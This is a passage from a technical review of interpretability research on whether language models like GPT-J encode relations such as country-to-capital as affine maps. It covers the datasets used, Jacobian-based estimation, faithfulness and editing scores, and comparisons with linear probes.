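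The table's counts of correct answers evidently leave out the eight pairs used as examples in each trial, since no relation has more correct answers than its size minus eight. This makes the filter look slightly stricter than it is. Excluding these pairs from the totals, GPT-J answered 49% of the factual test pairs correctly, 71% of the commonsense ones and 67% of the linguistic ones.

The relations behind these averages differ widely. Mothers, fathers, occupations and sporting positions account for about 60% of the factual losses. Most of the linguistic losses come from one relation, a word's last letter. GPT-J got about 28 of 233 right on that one and 91% right on the other five. One bias relation, from university degrees to genders, drops out because GPT-J got fewer than eight answers right. It got 76% right on the other six.

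The test set also depends on the model and on the examples in the prompt. The filter keeps about 15 of the dataset's 298 pairs of companies and chief executives for GPT-2 XL, 90 for GPT-J and 156 for LLaMA-13B. Comparing these models on this relation therefore partly means comparing different companies. For athletes' sporting positions, GPT-J got 243 right on average, with a standard deviation of 94 across trials that used different sets of eight athletes as examples.

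Hernandez and colleagues put their data and code online, and later studies have reused the dataset. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) use 25 of the factual relations, which together contain 10,488 different subjects and objects. They drop the relation between landmarks and continents because the answer is Antarctica in 74% of cases. They also estimate each affine map from eight examples, whether or not the model answers them correctly, and find that this works as well as using only correct ones. Because they don't have to select examples that each model answers correctly, they can use the same eight for every model and every stage of training.

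Christ and colleagues keep all 47 relations but score against the true object instead of the model's answer. They also call this score faithfulness, but their figures are not directly comparable with those of Hernandez and colleagues.

### The tasks made for function vectors

Todd and colleagues wanted to know whether function vectors are a general mechanism, so they collected a wider range of tasks, more than 40 in all. They concentrated on six: giving a word's antonym, capitalising its first letter, naming a country's capital, translating from English to French, putting a verb into the past tense and making a noun plural.

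In abstractive tasks, the answer does not appear in the prompt. Most of these ask for a related word, including a synonym, a country's currency, or the next or previous item in a sequence such as the days of the week. A few ask the model to classify a text, for example by deciding whether a film review is positive or which section of a newspaper a story belongs in. In extractive tasks, the answer is in the prompt and the model has to select it. It might pick the last of five words, the one fruit in a list of animals, or the only person named in a sentence. No fixed offset or matrix applied to a single word's vector could do these tasks, since the answer depends on the whole list or sentence.

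The researchers adapted some tasks from published datasets and made others, often with ChatGPT's help. Their 2,398 antonym pairs and 2,881 synonym pairs come from a 2017 collection by Nguyen and colleagues. They kept only pairs in which both words are single tokens, which avoids the problem of matching only the first token. The translation tasks, with 4,705 pairs for French, 5,154 for German and 5,200 for Spanish, come from a 2017 dataset by Conneau and colleagues. The researchers removed cognates from these tasks, presumably because a model could get them right by copying the input.

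When a word had several listed answers, such as "difficult" and "complex" as antonyms of "simple", they used GPT-4 to choose one and, at least for the antonyms and synonyms, checked the choice by hand. ChatGPT was a less reliable source of facts and listed national parks that don't exist, so they had to check that list too. Five of the tasks, including musicians' instruments and companies' products, come from the Relations dataset, so results on the two collections are not fully independent.

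They also kept a test item only if the model answered it correctly after ten solved examples. They got very similar results when they ran GPT-J without this filter. They did not test a function vector for a task if the model did poorly on it with ten examples compared with always giving the most common answer.

### Why leave the relation unnamed?

Unlike most prompts for the Relations dataset, the prompts for function vectors don't state the task. Each prompt contains ten solved examples, with the input on a line that starts with "Q:" and the output on a line that starts with "A:", followed by a new input. If the task is to name capitals, for example, the model has to infer this from the pairs.

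A function vector is supposed to carry the task, and one can test this only with a prompt that does not already supply it. Todd and colleagues use two such prompts. The zero-shot prompt contains a new input, such as Egypt, and no examples. The shuffled-label prompt has ten examples, but it pairs the inputs with random outputs, so that France might go with Lima. If adding the vector then produces "Cairo", the vector must have contributed something. With the template "The capital of {} is", the model could answer "Cairo" from the wording alone, even after shuffled examples. (Shuffling does not remove every clue. The outputs are still all cities, and a model can sometimes guess a task from that.)

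An affine map, by contrast, approximates how the model gets from the subject to the object in a text that already calls for the relation, so the text can name it. Hernandez and colleagues also tried prompts without the relation, such as "LeBron James basketball", to find out why affine maps often stop working in late layers. In "LeBron James plays the sport of basketball", the next token after the subject is "plays", and the model may discard information about the subject to predict that word. When the prompt omits the relation, the next token after the subject is the answer.

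### What the design choices make testable

A high score is weaker evidence when a relation has many subjects per object, a ratio called object cardinality. In the dataset's capital relation, each of the 24 countries has a different answer, so a map that ignored the subject would score about 4%. But 947 landmarks share only five continents, and always answering "Antarctica" would be right about three-quarters of the time before any filtering. Many-to-one relations are still useful because they are hard for an offset and easy for a matrix, but their scores mean little without the score for always guessing the most common object.

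A constant offset b cannot represent longer cycles, such as the days of the week, for the same reason it cannot represent antonyms. Adding b seven times would have to lead from Monday back to Monday, which is possible only if b is zero. The next-item and previous-item tasks contain such cycles, so a constant vector that performs them must do something other than shift one word's vector to another's.

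The choice between named entities and ordinary words affects what the model has to do. It needs a stored fact about a musician to name their instrument, but it can turn "walk" into "walked" by applying a rule that also works for verbs outside the dataset. A dataset with both kinds of relation allows a comparison if the prompt suits them all. Rohweder and colleagues, for example, use only the 28 relations about named entities because their method relies on the prompt "{} is known for", which makes no sense for a verb or an adjective.

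A model may associate a name with a different person from the one in the dataset, a problem that ordinary words mostly don't have. For example, the dataset includes an actor called Barry Sobel. Rohweder and colleagues found that "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust" were among the top five words that the model OLMo-3-7B associates with this name. They attribute this to Henry Sobel, a rabbi who is better known than the actor. An error about the actor's occupation therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the map for occupations is bad. They recommend checking which entity a model associates with each subject and counting cases of mistaken identity separately. A fixed list of subjects can't rule out such cases, because different models may associate the same name with different people.

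Researchers can use overlapping relations to test whether a map has captured the relation itself or something broader. For example, the Relations dataset has one list of countries' capitals and another of their largest cities, and 18 countries appear in both. In nine of these, the capital is also the largest city, as Paris is in France, so only the other nine can show which relation a map encodes.

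Rohweder and colleagues needed more countries like these, so they added some from a Wikipedia list and kept those for which the model answered both questions correctly. This gave them 22. For every country they rejected, the model had named the same city as both the capital and the largest city. So besides removing gaps in the model's knowledge, the correctness filter selected exactly the countries on which the model distinguishes the two relations.

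The mother and father relations would make an even stronger test, since they share 748 subjects and have the same kind of answer, but the affine maps for both almost never give the right name. The 47 relations otherwise have little in common. To study overlap systematically, Christ and colleagues built a set of 79 relations, many of which share a property such as country or gender, and another of 50 arithmetic relations such as "number plus 6".

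A result from a single template may reflect the wording as much as the relation, so Hernandez and colleagues tried four wordings for capitals and several for three other relations. Todd and colleagues took their function vectors from one format and tested them in 20 others, but these formats vary only the labels and punctuation. For example, some replace "Q:" and "A:" with "input:" and "output:", or with an arrow. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, varies the phrasing itself, with eight templates for each of 12 tasks, such as "The opposite of {X} is" and "antonym({X}) =". Nadaf's vectors always act on prompts that name the task, whereas the zero-shot prompts of Todd and colleagues contain no hint of it.

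*Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) uses whole sentences as subjects instead of words or names. Its four datasets cover each sentence's language, its tense, whether it states a fact or an opinion, and whether it is true. These datasets are far larger than most of the others, but three of them have only two or three possible answers, so guesses are often right. The table compares them with the other datasets.

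| Dataset | Compiled by | Relations or tasks | Pairs in each | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BATS | Gladkova and colleagues | 40 | 50 | Word pairs without prompts |
| Relations | Hernandez and colleagues | 47 | 19–994 | Templates that name the relation |
| Function-vector tasks | Todd and colleagues | More than 40 | Varies (197 capitals, 5,200 Spanish translations) | Prompts that leave the task unnamed |
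| Extended relations | Christ and colleagues | 79 | 6–147 | Many relations with a shared property |
| Arithmetic relations | Christ and colleagues | 50 | 101–201 | Adding or subtracting a fixed number |
| Twelve-task battery | Nadaf | 12 | 60–95 | Eight templates per task |
| Sentence properties | *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* | 4 | 8,090–10,000 | Whole sentences as subjects |

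## Can one affine map reproduce the model's answers?

Hernandez and colleagues wanted one affine map per relation that could replace everything a language model computes between reading a subject and giving the object. For GPT-J, the map's matrix has nearly 17 million entries, far too many to fit from their eight examples per relation, so they calculated the map from the model's derivatives.

### From the model to a matrix

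Take the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", which GPT-J continues with "trumpet". Let s be the hidden state at the last token of the subject's name, at some middle layer. Let o be the last-layer state at the end of the prompt. Everything the model does in between is a function F,

o = F(s, c),

where c is the rest of the prompt, including the words that express the relation. F runs through many layers and is certainly not linear over all possible inputs. But it may be close to affine if c stays the same and s only varies from one musician to another.

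For a function of one number, the derivative at a point gives the tangent line there. The equivalent for vectors is the Jacobian, a matrix J whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th number in o changes with the j-th number in s. Near a particular subject s₀, the first-order Taylor approximation of F is

F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀) = Js + [F(s₀) − Js₀].

This is an affine map, with W = J and b = F(s₀) − Js₀. Any smooth function has such an approximation close to any point, so we learn nothing about language models by finding one. It is more interesting if a map calculated at the hidden state for Miles Davis also works for Cat Stevens, whose hidden state may be far away.

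One subject might be unusual, so Hernandez and colleagues average over eight:

W = mean(Jᵢ), b = mean(F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ).

When Hernandez and colleagues calculate the Jacobian for one of the eight subjects, they include the other seven in the prompt as solved examples. The averages are unbiased if F is an affine map plus an error, and both the error and its derivative average to zero across subjects. On the project's web page, they report that five subjects are enough for a range of relations.

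### Why the matrix needs scaling up

The averaged Jacobian turns out to make too little difference between subjects. Hernandez and colleagues compared the change in F from one subject to another with the change that W predicts. The true change was about 2.5 times as large for athletes' sports and 4.2 times as large for countries' capitals. They therefore multiply the matrix by a constant β, which they set once for each model:

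LRE(s) = βWs + b.

It is easier to see what β does after rearranging the unscaled map:

Ws + b = mean(F(sᵢ)) + mean(Jᵢ(s − sᵢ)).

The first term is the average of the model's final states for the eight examples, so only the second term depends on the new subject. Rohweder and colleagues, who write the map in this form, call the first term the anchor. They note that if the second term is left unscaled, the anchor dominates and the map gives much the same object for every subject. Multiplying the second term by a β above 1 increases the subject's effect on the output.

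(Rohweder and colleagues scale the whole second term, whereas Hernandez and colleagues scale W and leave b alone. The two versions differ by (β − 1) × mean(Jᵢsᵢ). This vector is the same for every subject, so it can favour some answers over others but cannot change how the map distinguishes between subjects.)

Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the map and the full model give the same top token. If D is the final step that turns a state into a score for each token t, the two agree when

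argmaxₜ D(LRE(s))ₜ = argmaxₜ D(F(s, c))ₜ.

As a made-up example, suppose the only possible answers are "trumpet" and "guitar". In the anchor, "trumpet" leads by 1 point because most of the eight examples were trumpeters. Each new musician's term then raises or lowers this lead, and if the total is negative, the map's answer is "guitar".

| Musician | Model's answer | Musician's own term | Lead of "trumpet", β = 1 | Lead of "trumpet", β = 2.25 |
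|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miles Davis | trumpet | +0.6 | 1.6 | 2.35 |
| Louis Armstrong | trumpet | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.55 |
| Cat Stevens | guitar | −0.8 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| Jimi Hendrix | guitar | −0.6 | 0.4 | −0.35 |
| Eric Clapton | guitar | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

With β = 1, the map outputs "trumpet" for every musician, so its faithfulness is 2 out of 5, or 40%. With β = 2.25, faithfulness rises to 80%, and the map is wrong only for Clapton. Raising β to 3 would fix that error too, but at β = 6 the map would output "guitar" for Armstrong, because a large β also magnifies errors in the term that depends on the musician.

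GPT-J shows the same rise and fall. Average faithfulness across relations was 43% at β = 1, levelled off at 59% between 2 and 3, and fell to 52% at 5. At β = 0 the map outputs b for every subject, which still matched the model's answer in 17% of cases. Hernandez and colleagues chose β = 2.25.

They attribute the underestimate to layer normalisation, which rescales a state to a standard size before the next component uses it, so the Jacobian may give the right direction for a change but the wrong size. Another kind of curvature could have the same effect. If F were S-shaped and the examples lay on its two flat ends, the slope at every example would be close to zero even though F changed a great deal between them. Under either explanation, the assumption behind the averaging can't be quite right, because it implies that the best β is 1.

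β is not a fixed property of the model either. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) applied the method to GPT-J on the word pairs in BATS and found that β = 7 worked best. With that value, the map reached 95% faithfulness on 14 relations between word forms and 61% on the other relations.

### Which relations have a faithful map?

In GPT-J, faithfulness averaged above 60% over 24 trials per relation for 22 of the 46 relations that Hernandez and colleagues could score. This is the basis for their summary that 48% of relations have robust maps. Lowering the threshold to 50% would raise the count to 31 relations, or 67%.

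The table shows a selection, along with the causality score described below. It also includes results from Rohweder and colleagues, who repeated the measurement on OLMo-3-7B using only relations about named entities.

| Relation | Different objects | Faithfulness, GPT-J | Causality score, GPT-J | Faithfulness, OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective → comparative | 57 | 98% | 94% | – |
| Verb → past tense | 76 | 95% | 97% | – |
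| Country → largest city | 24 | 92% | 99% | 92% |
| Country → capital | 24 | 88% | 99% | 88% |
| Athlete → sport | 5 | 76% | 94% | 95% |
| Adjective → antonym | 95 | 69% | 86% | – |
| Musician → instrument | 6 | 59% | 76% | 89% |
| Country → currency | 23 | 58% | 98% | 40% |
| City → country | 21 | 44% | 89% | 89% |
| Star → constellation | 31 | 41% | 27% | 47% |
| Person → mother | 962 | 14% | 39% | 7% |
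| Person → father | 968 | 7% | 28% | 7% |
| Company → chief executive | 287 | 6% | 31% | 5% |

For antonyms, the affine map gives the same answer as GPT-J more than two-thirds of the time, when the answer can be any token in the model's vocabulary. A constant offset should not be able to produce antonyms.

The map for chief executives almost always fails, even though GPT-J names dozens of them correctly. None of the methods that Hernandez and colleagues tried got above 6% on this relation, at any layer or with any draw of examples. They infer that the model uses a more complicated, non-linear procedure for it. The relations that do worst mostly have people or companies as their objects, and they suggest that there are too many possible answers for the model to encode linearly at a single layer. The number of answers can't be the only reason, because the map for Pokémon evolutions, with only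 44 possible answers, scored 15%.

The pattern across relations also appears in models other than GPT-J. When Hernandez and colleagues ranked the relations by faithfulness in each model, the rank correlation was 0.85 between GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, 0.71 between GPT-J and LLaMA-13B, and 0.58 between GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-13B. They left presidents' years of birth and election out of the LLaMA-13B results because that model splits years into digits, so nearly every answer begins with "1". The results for OLMo-3-7B, a much newer model, are very close to GPT-J's at both extremes, capitals and chief executives.

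The two models differ by up to 45 percentage points in the middle of the table, and some of this probably comes from the settings. Rohweder and colleagues chose the layer and β separately for each relation to maximise faithfulness, using the same subjects they scored, which inflates the result. Hernandez and colleagues used one β for the whole model and chose the layers at which their edits worked best. For the relation between cities and their countries, they used layer 2, which may be too early for the best predictions.

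### Would a simpler map do as well?

Hernandez and colleagues tested four alternatives to see whether an easier method could match the full map's score. The full map was the most faithful in each of the dataset's four categories.

Using the logit lens is equivalent to applying a W that leaves s unchanged and setting b to zero. It would do well if the subject's state already looked like the answer. The next alternative is a pure offset, s + b, where b is the average of o − s over the eight examples. This is the transformer version of the hypothesis behind word analogies. Both did poorly, which suggests that the model has to transform the subject's state and not just shift it. Unlike in the old word-analogy tests, the offset was at a disadvantage here because s and o come from different layers and positions in the text.

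Linear regression, fitted to the same eight pairs of states, also did far worse. Eight output states contain 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 numbers, far too few to determine 17 million matrix entries, and the standard solution ignores differences between subjects outside the few directions in which the eight examples vary. A Jacobian describes how the output responds to changes in all 4,096 directions. The result therefore shows that derivatives provide much more information from eight examples than the states alone do, but not that regression is a bad way to find a linear map. Regression on hundreds of examples would be a fairer comparison.

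The fourth comparison applies the method to the subject's input vector, before the first layer. The low scores show that the map depends on more than the identity of the word. It also needs the information about the subject that the early layers add, a process Hernandez and colleagues call enrichment. Low scores are expected for a name like Miles Davis, because the input vector at the last token represents only the end of the name. For first names and genders, however, the input vector was the best place to apply the map.

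The solved examples come before the subject in the prompt, so they could have affected its state. The state at "Davis" might contain "trumpet" only because the examples had shown that the task was about instruments. To test this, Hernandez and colleagues applied maps estimated with solved examples to states from prompts that contained only the subject. The results were similar, so the state seems to contain the information even when nothing in the prompt indicates the relation.

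Hernandez and colleagues also report that their maps consistently beat random guessing, but always giving the most common answer is often a harder baseline to beat. Merullo and colleagues prefer the causality score because faithfulness can be high when a model repeats one token very often, as models do early in training. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) compared affine maps, fitted in a different way, with the most common answer. In models from four families, the maps beat that baseline by 33 to 37 percentage points, so repetition inflates the absolute scores but does not fully explain them.

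### Editing the subject

To test whether the model uses what the map describes, Hernandez and colleagues ran the map backwards. Suppose it holds for Miles Davis, with states s and o, and for Cat Stevens, with states s′ and o′. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

o′ − o = βW(s′ − s),

so the change that should turn one musician into the other is

Δs = (1/β) W⁻¹(o′ − o).

The fixed vector b has cancelled out, which means that the edit tests only the matrix, whereas faithfulness depends on both.

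Inverting W can amplify noise. Suppose W = diag(2, 0.01), which doubles the first number in a state and almost erases the second. Let o be (1, 0.3) and o′ be (−1, 0.4), and ignore β. Then o′ − o is (−2, 0.1), and the exact inverse gives Δs = (−1, 10). The 0.1 may be noise, but dividing it by 0.01 makes it the largest part of the edit. A low-rank pseudoinverse avoids this by inverting only the directions that W stretches most and setting the rest to zero. At rank 1, it gives Δs = (−1, 0).

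For GPT-J, Hernandez and colleagues selected ranks from 17 for names and genders to 243 for antonyms, out of a possible 4,096. Edits got worse at ranks above about 256, while faithfulness stayed level. Therefore, only a small fraction of the directions in the whole space matter for an edit.

An edit succeeds if adding Δs to the subject's state makes the target object, here "guitar", the model's top token. The causality score is the share of edits that succeed, so if three out of four trumpeters become guitarists, it is 75%. (Other experiments score the edit in the same way but choose the target differently. Here the target state o′ always comes from another subject in the same relation.)

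Hernandez and colleagues found that the edit had to be larger than the formula gives, so they left out the factor 1/β, which makes the edit 2.25 times as large in GPT-J. The matrix that predicts best and the matrix that edits best therefore have the same directions but different scales, which complicates the claim that the edit uses the same map in reverse.

The average causality score in GPT-J was 81%, well above the average faithfulness of 59%. Hernandez and colleagues found that the edit did about as well as an upper bound, which replaces s with the other subject's actual state s′. They also tried inserting the answer itself at the subject's position, either as the final state o′ or as the target word's row in the unembedding. Neither matched the edit's pattern of results, so the edit does not seem to work merely by writing the answer into the prompt's hidden states.

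After an edit, GPT-J also generates text that fits the new object. When the edit changed Apple to Google, GPT-J continued "Siri was created by" with "Google" and then mentioned Google Maps.

Some of the highest scores are less impressive than they look because the relations have only two possible answers. Edits succeeded every time for the gender and the typical age of people in an occupation, but suppressing the original answer may be enough to produce the other one. This can't explain the 99% success rate for capitals, which have 24 possible answers.

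### How closely do the two scores agree?

Relations with a high causality score also tend to have high faithfulness. The correlation across relations is 0.84 in GPT-J, 0.85 in GPT-2 XL and 0.83 in LLaMA-13B. We would expect this if both scores measured how well the map describes the model.

But Hernandez and colleagues chose β to maximize the correlation between faithfulness and causality. β affects only the faithfulness score, because they leave it out of the edit used to measure causality. The correlation was 0.84 at the β they chose, but only 0.58 at β = 1. The high correlation doesn't depend on one exact setting, since it stayed at 0.80 or above for every β they tried between 1.75 and 3.5.

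The correlation also depends on the layer. Hernandez and colleagues normally chose the layer and rank that gave the best edits. When they instead chose the settings that gave the highest faithfulness, the correlation fell to 0.74. This seems to be because edits stop working at an earlier layer than predictions do. An edit changes the state at one position after one layer, but by then attention heads may already have copied information about Miles Davis to later positions, which Hernandez and colleagues call leakage. The later the edit, the more of this information it misses. In support of this explanation, replacing the whole state with s′ also stops working at about the same layers, so the weakness is in the kind of intervention, not in the map.

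The selected layers fit this account. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the best edits came at layer 11 or earlier for every relation. When Rohweder and colleagues chose layers for faithfulness in OLMo-3-7B, they most often selected one about halfway through the model.

### Why do the predictions fail in late layers?

Faithfulness also falls in later layers. For athletes and their sports in GPT-J, the map works from about layer 7 to layer 17, and then its score drops steeply. Hernandez and colleagues suspect a mode switch, in which the hidden state at "James" in "LeBron James plays the sport of basketball" loses its information about him as it comes to encode the next word, "plays".

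When the prompt did not include the relation, as in "LeBron James basketball", faithfulness kept improving in the later layers, as the hypothesis predicts.

However, this result has a simpler explanation. Without the words after the subject, the subject's last token is also the last token of the prompt, so s and o are states at the same position. The later the layer s comes from, the less computation separates them, and at the last layer they are identical. An affine map would have to do well there even if no mode switch existed.

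When other words separate "James" from the end of the prompt, only attention heads can carry information between them, and fewer heads remain at each layer. After the last layer, changing s cannot affect o, so the Jacobian is zero and the map always outputs b. A drop at some layer before the end is therefore inevitable. The model might also erase the information, but showing this would require reading the late states directly, for example with a probe trained on them.

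### The attribute lens

Once estimated, a map can be applied to any hidden state, not just the kind of state used to estimate it. Hernandez and colleagues call this the attribute lens. It shows which object a state would produce for a chosen relation, whatever word comes next in the text. Applied to "Bill Bradley was a", the lens for sports and the lens for universities both gave confident answers. (Bradley, a US senator, had been a professional basketball player and had studied at Princeton.)

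The main test used the 11,891 prompts that repeat a falsehood and an equal number that state it once and then tell the model to repeat it exactly. The table shows how often the true object ranked first and how often it ranked in the top three, both in GPT-J's own output and in the lens's output at the last mention of the subject.

| Prompt | Method | True object first | In the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
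| Falsehood repeated | Model's output | 2% | 41% |
| Falsehood repeated | Attribute lens | 54% | 71% |
| Instruction to repeat | Model's output | 3% | 25% |
| Instruction to repeat | Attribute lens | 63% | 78% |

Hernandez and colleagues wrote the prompts to make the model give a false answer, and used only facts that it gets right without the distraction. The model's 2% score is therefore low by design, and the gap between it and the map's 54% does not show that the map is better at finding the truth. The 54% matters because the map's matrix and fixed vector come from ordinary prompts, yet they recover the right object that often from the subject's state in a text that asserts a wrong one. In these cases the falsehood has changed the model's output without removing the fact from the subject's state.

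Researchers have since used averaged Jacobians without choosing a relation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) averages them over a thousand varied prompts and many output positions, and leaves out the fixed vector. The result shows which words a hidden state makes the model more likely to say, now or later.

### What kind of mechanism would produce these scores?

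When faithfulness and edit success are both high, as they are for capitals, the later layers respond to differences between subjects much as the matrix describes. If only one score were high, the map might match the model by coincidence, or the edit might succeed because it makes a large change in roughly the right direction. These explanations are less plausible when both scores are high, particularly when the same eight examples produced the matrix for both tests.

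W summarises the combined effect of many attention heads and feed-forward networks on one kind of prompt, so the scores don't show that GPT-J stores a matrix for capitals in its weights. The component parts may be strongly non-linear even if their combined effect is nearly affine over the small region where the states for countries lie. The scores also don't show which heads or layers are responsible for that effect.

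Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, prove that a one-layer transformer can store facts by stacking a subject's answers in its vector, with one block of numbers for each relation. A small feed-forward network then selects the block for the relation named in the prompt. Choosing between blocks is non-linear, but once the relation is fixed, extracting its block is linear. A model built like this would therefore be non-linear overall and still have an accurate affine map for every relation. They also found this solution in experiments on small models trained on artificial facts, but how much of GPT-J works this way remains an open question.

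Low faithfulness is harder to interpret, because it may reflect either the model or the method. The map for chief executives predicts 6% of GPT-J's answers, yet edits based on the same matrix succeed 31% of the time, so the matrix captures part of the relation. The experiments by Hernandez and colleagues show that averaging eight local derivatives does not give a good affine map for such relations. A better map may exist, so the results do not establish their conclusion that the model decodes these relations non-linearly. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* trained linear probes to match a model's answers about whole sentences and found linear structure that the Jacobian method had missed.

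## Do other tests of linearity agree?

Other researchers have looked for linear structure with different methods, which helps show whether the Jacobian-based LRE's failures come from the method or the model. Xia and Kalita (*Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*) kept the derivatives but applied them to BATS and simplified the map. Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (*Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, 2023) turned the derivatives into a classifier. Nedumpozhimana and colleagues, Ravfogel and colleagues, and Valer and colleagues (*Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*) fitted matrices directly to data, without derivatives. The scores from these studies are not comparable because the studies fit different things and count different answers as correct.

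| Study | What it fits | Data | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and Kalita | Averaged Jacobian, with and without the fixed vector | BATS pairs as prompts, eight examples per map | The model's top token |
| Nedumpozhimana and colleagues | A matrix that sends related pairs to zero | Extended BATS, at least 100 pairs per relation | The dataset's pairs, including those used for fitting |
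| Valer and colleagues | A linear probe of the model's answer probabilities | Four sets of 8,090–10,000 sentences | The model's answer and, separately, the true one |
| Ravfogel and colleagues | An affine probe of the answer's unembedding row | 42 relations, 328–1,662 subjects per category | The true answer's first token |
| Chanin and colleagues | One direction per object, from an inverted LRE | 39 relations from the Relations dataset | The true object, where the model also gets it right |

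### A matrix without the fixed vector

Xia and Kalita wrote prompts for 38 of the 40 BATS relations and estimated affine maps for GPT-J. They then used the matrix alone, without the fixed vector b. On 14 relations between word forms, the matrix gave the same top token as GPT-J 90% of the time, compared with 95% for the full map. On the other relations, the matrix matched GPT-J 40% of the time and the full map 61%.

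Removing b also removes the need for β, because multiplying Ws by a positive number does not change which token scores highest. More importantly, it removes a fixed vector that could supply a default answer, so if the matrix alone maps "student" to "students", the answer has to come from the subject's state.

For other relations, the fixed vector b can account for much of the full map's accuracy. When Xia and Kalita tested Llama-7b on the colours of things in languages other than English, the matrix alone scored 19% and the full map 70%. Adding b to the subject's state, without the matrix, scored 45%. Colours have few possible answers, so a constant push towards the common ones produces many correct answers.

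In GPT-J, neither of two additive methods could reproduce the word-form relations, although inflection had the most consistent offsets in word vectors. Xia and Kalita tested only prediction and did not edit any hidden states. They also used the best layer from 3 to 9 for each relation, which raises every score a little.

### A perfect fit that proves little

Nedumpozhimana and colleagues measured how far a relation is from being linear. They join the vectors of two words end to end, so that a pair (e₁, e₂) becomes one long vector, and look for a matrix M that minimises the average of

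‖M(e₁, e₂)‖² over related pairs,

while keeping the same quantity at 1 or more for every unrelated pair. An error of zero means that M separates the two kinds of pair perfectly. They doubled BATS to about 100 first words per relation and took word vectors from GloVe and from the final layers of RoBERTa and ModernBERT, two models built to represent text.

The error was zero for inflection and derivation in all three, 0.45 to 0.47 for encyclopedic relations, and 0.81 to 0.92 for lexicographic ones. Nedumpozhimana and colleagues conclude that one-to-one relations are more likely to have a linear encoding than one-to-many or many-to-many ones.

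But the zeros are almost guaranteed. A GloVe vector has 300 numbers, so a joined pair has 600, and no derivational relation has more than 202 related pairs. Hundreds of directions are therefore at right angles to every related pair. A matrix that keeps only those directions maps all the related pairs to exactly zero, and scaling up the matrix moves the unrelated pairs above 1 while the related pairs stay at zero.

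This fails only if an unrelated pair is itself a weighted sum of related ones. In a one-to-one relation with linearly independent word vectors, that can't happen. In a many-to-many relation it happens easily. Suppose the list pairs India with Hindi and English, and the UK with English only. Then

(UK, Hindi) = (UK, English) − (India, English) + (India, Hindi).

Any matrix that sends the three true pairs on the right to zero does the same to the false pair on the left, whatever the word vectors are. This happens only when words have several answers and share some of them with other words. The errors therefore depend heavily on the lists of pairs, which would explain why the three sets of vectors differ by less than 0.02 on encyclopedic relations. Random vectors would also get a perfect score on plurals. To learn something about the models, one would have to test M on pairs left out of the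 fit.

### Matching the model's probabilities

Valer and colleagues did hold out data. They gave a model a sentence with an instruction to classify it, for example by tense, and recorded the probability of each permitted answer. They then trained a probe to predict those probabilities from the model's hidden state when given only the sentence. The probe has one weight vector and one constant for each answer.

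They trained it to minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If the model gives answer y the probability p(y) and the probe gives it q(y), the divergence is

KL = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)], summed over the answers.

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. Suppose the model gives "past" 90% and "present" 10%, while the probe gives them 60% and 40%. Both favour "past", so they would match on a test of faithfulness, but the divergence is 0.23. Low divergence is therefore a stricter requirement than agreement on the top answer.

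The table shows results for the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B on held-out sentences. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. For the shuffled baseline, Valer and colleagues trained the probe on hidden states paired with the answers to other sentences.

| Property of the sentence | F1 against Llama's answers | Shuffled baseline | F1 against true labels | KL divergence |
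|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| Tense | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| True or false | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| Fact or opinion | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.10 |

On the task in the last row, telling facts from opinions, Llama scores slightly below a baseline that always gives the most common label. Yet the probe predicts Llama's answers well, so it must be reproducing many of Llama's mistakes, of the kind that the Relations dataset filters out.

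A probe can also match a model for a trivial reason. If the model gives every sentence the same probabilities, the constants alone are enough to copy it. Valer and colleagues check for this with a collapse score,

1 − H(average of p) + average of H(p),

where H is entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The score is 1 when the model's probabilities never change. It was 0.91 for Gemma-2-2B on facts and opinions, so that case can't tell us anything about linearity. On the language task, where Gemma's collapse score was only 0.22, the probe still reached an F1 of just 0.62 against Gemma's answers.

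In Llama, language and tense were already easy to read in early layers, while truth and subjectivity were easiest to read in the middle layers. Rewording the truth question to ask for "Valid" or "Invalid", or for "Yes" or "No", changed the middle-layer score by only 0.01. Giving the language task in Italian lowered its middle-layer score from 0.98 to 0.90. Since the permitted answers change with the wording, each version needs its own probe. The experiment shows that each wording has a linear readout, but not that the same readout works for all of them.

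Valer and colleagues' version of the Jacobian method came close to the probe only on truth. The comparison was uneven, though, because the Jacobian method had five examples while the probe had more than 6,000 sentences. The Jacobian method also needed a different prompt. With that prompt, the output sometimes leaned heavily towards particular answers, such as "Arabic" and "Swahili" for Gemma.

### Predicting the answer's own vector

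Ravfogel and colleagues used a different kind of probe to test facts about named entities. The unembedding matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and their probe maps a subject's hidden state to a vector that should point in the same direction as the row for the correct answer's first token. They had Claude list entities and their attributes and told it to skip any entity it was unsure about. They then tested the probe on the 20% of subjects held out from training.

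They report the mean reciprocal rank. The probe's output ranks the whole vocabulary, and the score for each subject is 1 divided by the rank of the right token, so a right token in second place scores 0.5. At the best layer, the average score over five models was 0.69 for people, 0.58 for companies, 0.56 for buildings, 0.55 for programming languages and 0.44 for films.

Four of the twelve relations for films have a person as the answer (director, producer, screenwriter and lead actor), while none of the seven relations for people does. This fits Hernandez and colleagues' finding that relations whose answers are people do worst, although category averages are not enough to confirm it.

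For people, the score was already 0.44 at layer 0, where the state contains only the tokens of the name. So nearly two-thirds of the final score, 0.69, is available before the model has processed anything, presumably from common answers and hints in the name. The increase after layer 0 is better evidence than the final score that the model adds the facts to the subject's state in linear form.

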